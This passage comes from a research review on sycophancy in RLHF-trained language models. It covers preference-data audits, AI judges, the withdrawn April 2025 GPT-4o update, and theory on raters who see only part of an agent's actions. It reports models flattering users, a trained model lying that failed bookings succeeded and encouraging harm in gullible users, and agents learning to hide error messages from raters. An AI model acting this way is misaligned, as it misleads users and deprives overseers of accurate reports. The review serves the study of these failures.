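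They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and graded those in which the user made at least one claim, 41,783 in all. Their main measure, the agreeability gap, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
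|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable responses weak and point out that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment.

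A preference that looks small in an audit, such as 59%, can matter a good deal after heavy training. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user were preferred over correcting one with 59% probability. Starting from a base model that agrees 30% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 5 would agree more than 70% of the time. If the probability were 52.5%, it would agree 41% of the time. The pooled figures can't establish the preference for agreeing with mistaken users, because they include many users who were right.

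The three groups of raters had different tasks. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put their own questions to two models and vote for the answer they prefer. For Community Alignment, a project meant to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. The Chatbot Arena visitors, who judged answers to their own questions, had by far the strongest preference for responses that said an invalid moral claim was right. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

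Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the contrast comes partly from how each project framed the judgment, but the people, prompts and responses also differed. In Chatbot Arena the two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may often have come from the more capable model. Community Alignment also had more ties (70%, against 52% in Chatbot Arena), and ties shrink the gap whatever the raters prefer. If Chatbot Arena had the same share of ties as Community Alignment, its overall +8.6 would be about +5.4.

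The −2.3 may also be due to chance. With that many ties, distinguishing it from zero would take roughly 2,200 independent pairs, and the published breakdown includes any category with more than 100. The +23.4 is too large to be chance, so the two datasets do differ on invalid moral claims, but instructions are only one of several possible explanations.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, had found a similarly small preference using a broader definition. They define "social sycophancy" as protecting the user's self-image too much, which includes validating the user's feelings, giving vague guidance and accepting the user's framing of a problem. In 1,445 pairs of responses to requests for advice, drawn from three preference datasets, 38% of the preferred responses and 33% of the dispreferred ones validated the user. The rates of vague guidance were 58% and 54%, and the rates of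 accepting the user's framing did not differ significantly. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, only 5% of the preferred responses and 4% of the dispreferred ones validated the user.

The same paper compared 11 chat models with people answering the same requests. The models validated the user 72% of the time and the people 22%. A five-point difference in the preference data could lead to this fifty-point difference in behaviour only if optimization were strong or other stages of training contributed.

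Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that training stages other than preference training contribute a great deal to sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it level or lowered it in the other five. SmolLM3's score on the ELEPHANT questions rose from 41% to 77% before preference training began.

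Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training text activated a direction in the model's internal activity that they had linked to sycophancy. For all three models, the chosen responses in the preference data scored higher on average than the rejected ones. This is puzzling because it seems to predict a rise in sycophancy every time. But the covariance in Theorem 1 is computed over the responses of the model in training, and a preference dataset can contain very different responses. Approval may also have had an earlier, indirect influence, because commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the supervised examples.

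These findings make the conjecture's conditions harder to meet. Neutral raters leave a model about as sycophantic as supervised fine-tuning made it. Removing the sycophancy would require instructed raters who prefer corrections, and enough training on their choices to undo the effects of the earlier stages.

### Reward models and AI judges

Even with well-instructed raters, the reward model may learn something they didn't intend. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model produce two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with the feature exaggerated. They also rewrote the plainer version, so that signs of rewriting wouldn't give the other one away. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

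Four reward models trained on the same public collection of comparisons scored the same pairs. Their choices conflicted with the human majority 39% of the time, averaged over the features. The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Reward models and people disagreed most about vagueness and jargon, where their choices conflicted more than half the time.

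Sycophancy didn't follow this pattern. The questions all expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the exaggerated answers gushed about the user's insight. People chose the gushing answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues had asked the raters to pay close attention and explain each choice in writing, but hadn't warned them about flattery. These raters had no general preference for flattery that training could have amplified.

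When the researchers retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the sycophantic answer always lost, disagreement with people on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models were already stricter about sycophancy than the raters, and the new data made them stricter still. This is a failure if the developer wants to match people's choices, but some progress if the aim is to reduce flattery.

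In the same experiment, three commercial language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) acted as judges and picked the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time. An 80–20 preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, nearly seven times the gap for a 55–45 preference. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges to save money may therefore introduce a much stronger preference for sycophancy than the human raters had. But an AI judge follows written instructions, which a researcher can rewrite and then retrain with as often as the budget allows.

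### Forty rubrics for an AI judge

Bhattacharjee and colleagues began with 3,602 values derived from a catalogue of values that AI assistants had expressed in real conversations. They searched for 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic responses, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy.

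Some of the rubrics rewarded leaving users' factual errors uncorrected. Under the social harmony rubric, for example, the judge was to favour responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers paired each rubric that emphasised a value with one that prioritised its opposite, and also trained a comparison model with a neutral judge.

The experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses and the judge scores them. Training then makes a response more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below, in proportion to the difference divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of that division, a slight preference for agreement can have as much influence as a strong one if the judge rates the responses equally in every other respect.

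After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested each model on about 3,300 fixed prompts, using a separate grader that never saw the training rubric. They counted how often the model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim when it should have pushed back.

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20 models) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20 models) | 36.93% |

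For each of the 20 values, the model trained with the emphasising rubric agreed inappropriately more often than its partner. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so it was still widening when training stopped.

This is direct evidence that instructions to a rater can change the outcome of approval training even when the objective, algorithm and starting model stay the same. It also shows how an instruction writer can encourage sycophancy without meaning to, since a request for supportive answers sounds harmless. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers selected these values for the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. They also used only one small model.

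The suppressing rubrics lowered the neutral rate by only about one point and left more than a third of the responses inappropriately agreeable. This result doesn't test Greenblatt's recipe, though at first it seems to count against it. The opposite of supportiveness is coldness or indifference, which isn't the same as correcting people who are wrong, and the rubrics weren't designed as warnings about sycophancy with good and bad examples. Adding an arm with a rubric of that kind would have been easy and more informative.

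### Instructions to human raters

Human raters have had instructions about truth and helpfulness from the beginning. When contractors compared outputs to train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they had contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor could reasonably prefer a pleasant answer with a mistake in it to a correct but unhelpful one only under the first instructions. OpenAI didn't train a second model on comparisons made under the later priorities, so there is no result to compare.

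OpenAI also screened applicants to be InstructGPT raters by testing how often they agreed with its researchers, and generally turned away those who agreed less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes InstructGPT as following an "extension" model, in which raters' judgments stand in for the designers'. InstructGPT, a founding example of approval training, was therefore trained on the approval of people whom OpenAI had selected and coached. A developer who wanted raters to value correction could have selected and coached them for that.

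When instructions are vague, raters interpret them in their own ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in their position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The rater who reads it as emotionally supportive has a reason to choose agreement that the one who reads it as informative lacks, and a more precise instruction could remove that reason. Asking raters the same question twice wouldn't expose the difference, because each may stick to one reading.

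Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on decades of survey research in which people's answers changed with the wording of a question and often didn't reflect stable opinions. In their own analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They didn't study sycophancy, but if raters often form their opinions as they answer, instructions can influence them more than the phrase "human preferences" suggests.

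*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on a family of reward models from the Chinese company Skywork, contains the closest thing to a controlled test with human raters. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons, each under a different protocol. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also saw notes on the task and guidelines for judging it, both written by a language model. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which allowed search engines and advanced language models. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set, starting each time from a model that averaged 71.0 on standard tests.

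The bare protocol raised the average by 0.4 points, the notes and guidelines by 1.1, and the full protocol by 3.2. Reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.7 that the guidelines added barely exceeds that existing difference. The full protocol had a much clearer effect, which suggests that these annotators gained more from being able to look things up than from being told what to look for. But the tests measured the reward models' general accuracy, not how highly they scored flattery, and a warning about flattery might well have a different effect from general guidelines.

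As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle Greenblatt's conjecture. Researchers would give the same human raters two sets of instructions, one with a warning about sycophancy and one without, and train a language model on each set of choices. The gap is odd because collecting the choices would take little work. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from a 45% one takes about 400 comparisons under each set of instructions, and the 266 misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues collected could serve as prompts. If the warning didn't change the raters' choices, the training would be unnecessary.

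More is known about how changes in raters' choices change the model. Cheng, Yu and colleagues built preference pairs by rule from requests where they knew how people had responded. They marked the validating response as preferred when people had validated the user, and the other response when people had not. They then trained Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

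Before training on the new pairs, the model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did on general requests for advice, and 58 points more often on posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. After training, it validated users 12 points *less* often than people on held-out advice requests, and 3 points less often on the forum posts. This is strong evidence for the last step of Greenblatt's argument, since it shows that preference training removes this kind of flattery, and overshoots, when the labels consistently favour the less flattering response.

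The researchers also tried to reduce framing sycophancy by training another copy of the model on pairs in which the winning response challenged a dubious premise, but it still accepted users' premises about as often as before. Raters might struggle with this kind of sycophancy too, because a response can accept a premise without mentioning it. It probably falls outside Greenblatt's conjecture, which covered only blatant cases.

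### Instructing the model instead of the raters

A developer can skip the raters and put the instruction in the model's prompt. This is the easiest remedy, but the evidence so far suggests it's unreliable. *SWAY* (2026), which tested six models on moral judgments, preferences and debates, found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy could make models more sycophantic.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues also had mixed results. When they told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models stopped affirming users altogether, even where affirmation was appropriate. When they added "when it is appropriate to do so", the models applied the instruction almost always or almost never. The qualified instruction made GPT-4o more sycophantic by one measure and harsher than people by another. On posts by Reddit wrongdoers, the model went from validating the writer 76 percentage points more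 often than people did to 92 points more often, but from accepting the writer's framing 34 points more often than people to 43 points less often.

For *Ask Don't Tell*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy. They wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each as a statement with the same content. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in reply to the questions. Replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy on the graders' scale. Statements with "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than those with "I believe", which drew more than plain statements.

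This suggested turning the user's statement into a question before answering it. The researchers tried this with a separate model doing the rewriting and with a single model told to rephrase first. Both reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, plausibly because the question no longer contains a strong opinion to match, so the model doesn't have to judge how much agreement is too much. But most of the topics lacked a clear right answer, so the result may not apply to the mistaken factual beliefs in the tests by Sharma and colleagues.

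These remedies work when the model is used and do not change the trained model. Inoculation prompting puts the instruction into training, and the instruction asks for the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, tests this on sycophancy with Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model. The training data are greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposes the correct answer. A model fine-tuned on them can learn to confirm any answer the user proposes, including wrong ones.

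Wichers and colleagues trained a model on prompts with an instruction to treat the user's answer as correct, then tested it without the instruction. It was less sycophantic than a model trained without the instruction. With the instruction present, the model already gives the agreeing response a high probability, so the loss is low and training does less to make the model agreeable in general. The method needs no raters or new answers because it only adds the instruction to existing data. But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, where the responses are fixed in advance. In RLHF the model writes its own responses, so a request for sycophancy in the training prompts would also change which responses the raters see.

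## Training on users' own ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can rewrite the instructions they give paid annotators, but ChatGPT users who click the thumbs-up button have no instructions and are rating replies to their own messages. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using training that included a new reward based on these clicks. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users.

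### The update and its withdrawal

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

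OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These signals cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory (the feature that carries information about a user from one chat to the next), and new ways of using user feedback, such as an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

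Before its release, the update did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but the release process didn't test for it. OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

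The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Part of the training rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks, so counting those clicks mostly showed whether that training had worked.

### An unplanned experiment

OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Shapira and colleagues' derivation shows how such changes can still go wrong together. When a developer adds several rewards together, their reward gaps also add up, each scaled by its weight.

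Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old rewards together score agreeing with a mistaken user 0.30 below correcting them, a gap of −0.30. Three changes then raise the gap by 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. The gap stays negative after any single change but reaches +0.10 after all three. At β = 5, a base model that agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time would agree 9% of the time under the old rewards, at most 17% with any single change, and 41% with all three. Testing each change separately may therefore not be enough.

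The incident is good evidence that the amount of sycophancy depends on what the developer puts into training. One company used the same general method on the same line of models, and a new mixture of rewards and data made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The contribution of the thumbs-up reward is much less certain. OpenAI changed several things at once and has published no ablation, in which it would retrain the model with one change left out. It says only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also hasn't explained what makes up its primary reward signal, so outsiders can't tell whether that signal also included human preferences.

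Human approval was not new to GPT-4o's training either. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That is hard to reconcile with the later description of an additional reward signal, unless OpenAI had used the clicks differently before. Either way, earlier versions had learned from human approval without failing this badly, and OpenAI fixed the problem by going back to one of them.

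The episode supports the claim that training on users' reactions tends to increase flattery when the other rewards are too weak to offset it. Some critics took it as proof that such training will inevitably go wrong, but it doesn't support a claim that strong.

### Rating a reply to one's own message

Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about author-coupled labelling, in which people rate replies to their own prompts, offers a reason why users' ratings might favour agreement with false claims more than annotators' ratings do. An annotator may well know that a stranger's claim is false, but the person who made the claim usually believes it, so a reply that agrees seems correct to them as well as pleasant.

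The effect could be large even if nobody likes flattery. Suppose one person in ten believes a certain myth. Believers choose a reply that endorses the myth over one that corrects it in 80% of comparisons, and everyone else does so in 35%. If random strangers judge the replies, the endorsing one wins 39.5% of comparisons, the reward gap is −0.43, and training makes the model correct the myth more often. If the believers who brought up the myth judge the replies, the endorsing one wins 80% of comparisons, the gap is +1.39, and training makes the model endorse the myth more often.

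This would also limit how much instructions to raters can achieve. A warning about flattery may help a rater who knows the user is wrong and chooses the kinder answer anyway, but it does little for one who shares the user's mistake.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture, and comparing Chatbot Arena with HH-RLHF can't establish whether it is true. Researchers could test it directly by showing the same replies to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, then comparing their choices.

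### Models that learned whom to flatter

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) pointed out another difference between users and annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so training can reward only tactics that work on annotators in general. But when the user does the rating, the user's messages contain clues about who will judge the reply.

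The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained for safety, and had other language models play the users. In each round the model held conversations, the simulated users gave positive or negative feedback, and training made the approved replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This feedback was the only reward. The four kinds of conversation were therapy-like talks with people who wanted support for a harmful habit, attempts to book travel, advice to people who were unsure about doing something harmful, and political questions.

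Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see this and tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned an error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

The researchers then made the therapy users more realistic. Only 2% of them now approved of harmful encouragement, and the background descriptions of that 2% contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while still giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions contained no mention of gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

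The reward-gap derivation predicts this if the gap is positive for prompts with signs of a user who rewards encouragement and negative for all others. The average over all users can look excellent, and general tests may miss the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests on their own models. They often found no change from the original model even when every user gave exploitable feedback, and they found no difference when 2% of users did.

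The obvious countermeasures worked poorly. The researchers mixed in preference data from safety training, up to 75% of the total, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about successful bookings and started talking users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

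These experiments show what can happen when user approval is the only reward and the users behave as the researchers specified. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward a model for harming them. OpenAI, by contrast, used thumbs-up ratings as one reward signal among several. In both the experiments and the GPT-4o incident, offline evaluations looked good although the model's behaviour had worsened. But OpenAI described a general change that was obvious within a weekend, and did not report any targeting of vulnerable users.

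Memory features give models more information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real interaction context from 38 users. Models tended to agree more with this context, and memory profiles had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. The study shows that a profile can change how much a model flatters a particular person, but it tested finished models, so it doesn't show that training on ratings taught them to use profiles this way.

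### How people rate flattery, and what it does to them

Users' ratings can reward sycophancy only if people rate sycophantic replies more highly. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) tested this in three experiments with US participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They then read one reply that either affirmed or criticized their imagined actions. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

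The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
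| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophancy had much the same effect on people's judgment and willingness to make amends whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, and often described it as "objective" or "honest".

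Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments don't give a win rate, but the published confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. In the live chats, quality ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random participant from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time, which is a modest preference.

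The preference was no stronger among people who discussed their own conflicts than among people who imagined one, which is mildly surprising if author-coupling matters. But this isn't a fair test, because the researchers asked the second group to answer as if the conflict were theirs, and reading a single reply differs from having a long chat.

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The participants' preference for affirmation may therefore partly be a dislike of blunt criticism. They might have liked tactful criticism more, just as the Claude 2 reward model scored explained corrections higher than curt ones.

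Cheng and colleagues argue that sycophancy is "structurally reinforced" by training objectives and user incentives, and that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce its harms. Their experiments support the first step of that argument, that people reward affirmation, but the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings. The GPT-4o incident is some evidence against the claim about markets. Users in the A/B test liked the model, but user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it decided, two days after the release, that the update had failed.

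### Sycophancy scores since the rollback

OpenAI tried a more lasting remedy with its next main model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model's output less than further training does. OpenAI therefore scored the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had rolled back the April update months earlier, so these improvements go beyond undoing that update.

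OpenAI kept using human feedback. GPT-5 includes a router that decides which version answers each message, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include how often users prefer a response. OpenAI's description leaves open whether thumbs-up clicks were still part of the reward for the language models themselves. The reduction is therefore evidence that an opposing reward, much like the penalty Shapira and colleagues derived, can counteract the effect of rewarding approval, but not that users' ratings had become less biased.

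*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that training directly against measured sycophancy may teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice, though it still counts the change as a large improvement in the short term. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, screening out lies led to subtler steering, which gives the worry some support. OpenAI's measurements on real traffic would answer the objection only if the grader could recognize subtle flattery.

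Users soon complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer. OpenAI's notice, quoted in the developer forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, promised touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for handling distress, and introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can foster reliance without agreeing with anything false.

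Anthropic has reported a similar decline in sycophancy. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 in tests with Petri, its automated auditing tool, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-check of the two companies' announcements.

These results can't be joined into one long trend. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing the test sets, graders and policies. The card opens with seven safety findings, which cover hacking, monitoring and other risks, but not sycophancy. In the tests for users under 18, Astra did better on emotional reliance than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

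Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a November 2026 article by the Russian journalist Губайловский, reported on a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invented references. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. This finding and the companies' figures could both be right if the improvement doesn't extend far beyond what the companies measure. Their figures compare particular models on tests they chose, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score.

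## Raters who cannot check the answer

Greenblatt's conjecture about rater instructions covered only bad answers that people can recognize, perhaps with an AI's help. A stronger argument concerns answers that raters can't check. A rater who can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one will give the most convincing answer the highest reward, whether or not it is right. Telling the rater to value truth doesn't help, because the rater is already choosing whichever answer looks true.

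Training can still make answers more accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a base model's answers are right and convincing, 10% are right but unconvincing, 20% are wrong but convincing, and 40% are wrong and unconvincing. If raters reward only answers that convince them, heavy training removes the unconvincing answers and keeps the original 3 to 2 ratio of right to wrong among the rest. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but the share of answers that are wrong and convincing doubles from 20% to 40%. Accuracy falls only if wrong answers are convincing more often than right ones.

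### A hidden error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the argument for an agent whose raters see only part of what happens. These raters want the right things. From what they see, they form a belief about what happened, average the value of the possibilities under that belief, and choose between two records according to the Bradley-Terry model. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgments of what really happened. With unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, it therefore selects the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that looks best to the raters on average, which may not be the best one.

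In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the error message loses 1 more. After a hidden failure, the log looks exactly as if the agent had installed the driver and stopped. Suppose that a rater who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, and that attempts at CUDA succeed half the time.

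| | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Failure, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Failure, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Average if the agent shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average if the agent hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The −2 is the average of 1, for an agent that stopped after the driver, and −5, for one that hid a failure. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and suspects them half the time.

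Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error in how a rater sees a policy. The overestimation error is the average amount by which outcomes look better than they are, counting zero for outcomes that don't. The underestimation error is the same for outcomes that look worse than they are. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with another policy, if it has a higher overestimation error and looks better overall. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but is actually worse, because it gives up something of value to make a good impression. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. In the example, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, so it is deceptive inflation.

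Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If RLHF then selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't among those that look best, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the truly optimal one. The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

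The selected policy looks better than the optimal one but is actually worse, so its apparent value exceeds its true value by more than the optimal policy's does. The selected policy must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the optimal one.

The theorem describes what a failure must look like if one occurs. It doesn't show that partial observation always causes a failure, or how often it does.

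### What suspicion can and can't fix

Telling the rater to value truth would change nothing in this example, since the rater's values are already correct, but telling the rater to be suspicious could help. If the rater thinks there is more than a 5/6 chance that a bare log hides a failure, hidden failures look worse than visible ones, and RLHF trains the agent to show its errors. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding an error. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different penalties and levels of suspicion, the agents' behaviour switched at the predicted threshold.

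Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose an attempt to install CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a bare log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4, but correctly values attempting CUDA and showing any errors at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is called overjustification. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no fixed level of suspicion makes RLHF select the right policy.

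Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which no choices by the raters would help. Their case is abstract, but a concrete example is an agent that can try to repair a fault, cover it up so that it looks repaired, or report that it can't repair it. Sometimes the agent tries to repair the fault, fails, and reports that. If raters prefer faults that look repaired, covering up gets more reward than trying to repair, because a cover-up never ends in a report. If they prefer reports, the agent always reports. Either way, it doesn't learn to try the repair, even if that would be best.

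The problem disappears if the rater knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly. A rater who knew that the agent hid every failure would interpret a bare log after an attempt as a sign of failure, and would value the policy correctly on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and raters can't know the exact policy of a model that is still in training. But raters who later found hidden failures would become more suspicious, whereas the theorem keeps their beliefs fixed while the policy changes.

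A developer could also take the raters' limited view into account when inferring what they value. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had selected a bad policy. It produced the optimal policy in three, although they attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the developer can't tell from the rater's choices whether the rater values both kinds of success equally. The method also requires the developer to know what raters believe when they see each log, which is hard outside a simulation.

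### Persuading evaluators with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument with language models and people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the official tests (34 on average).

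For the reading questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two easiest official tests.

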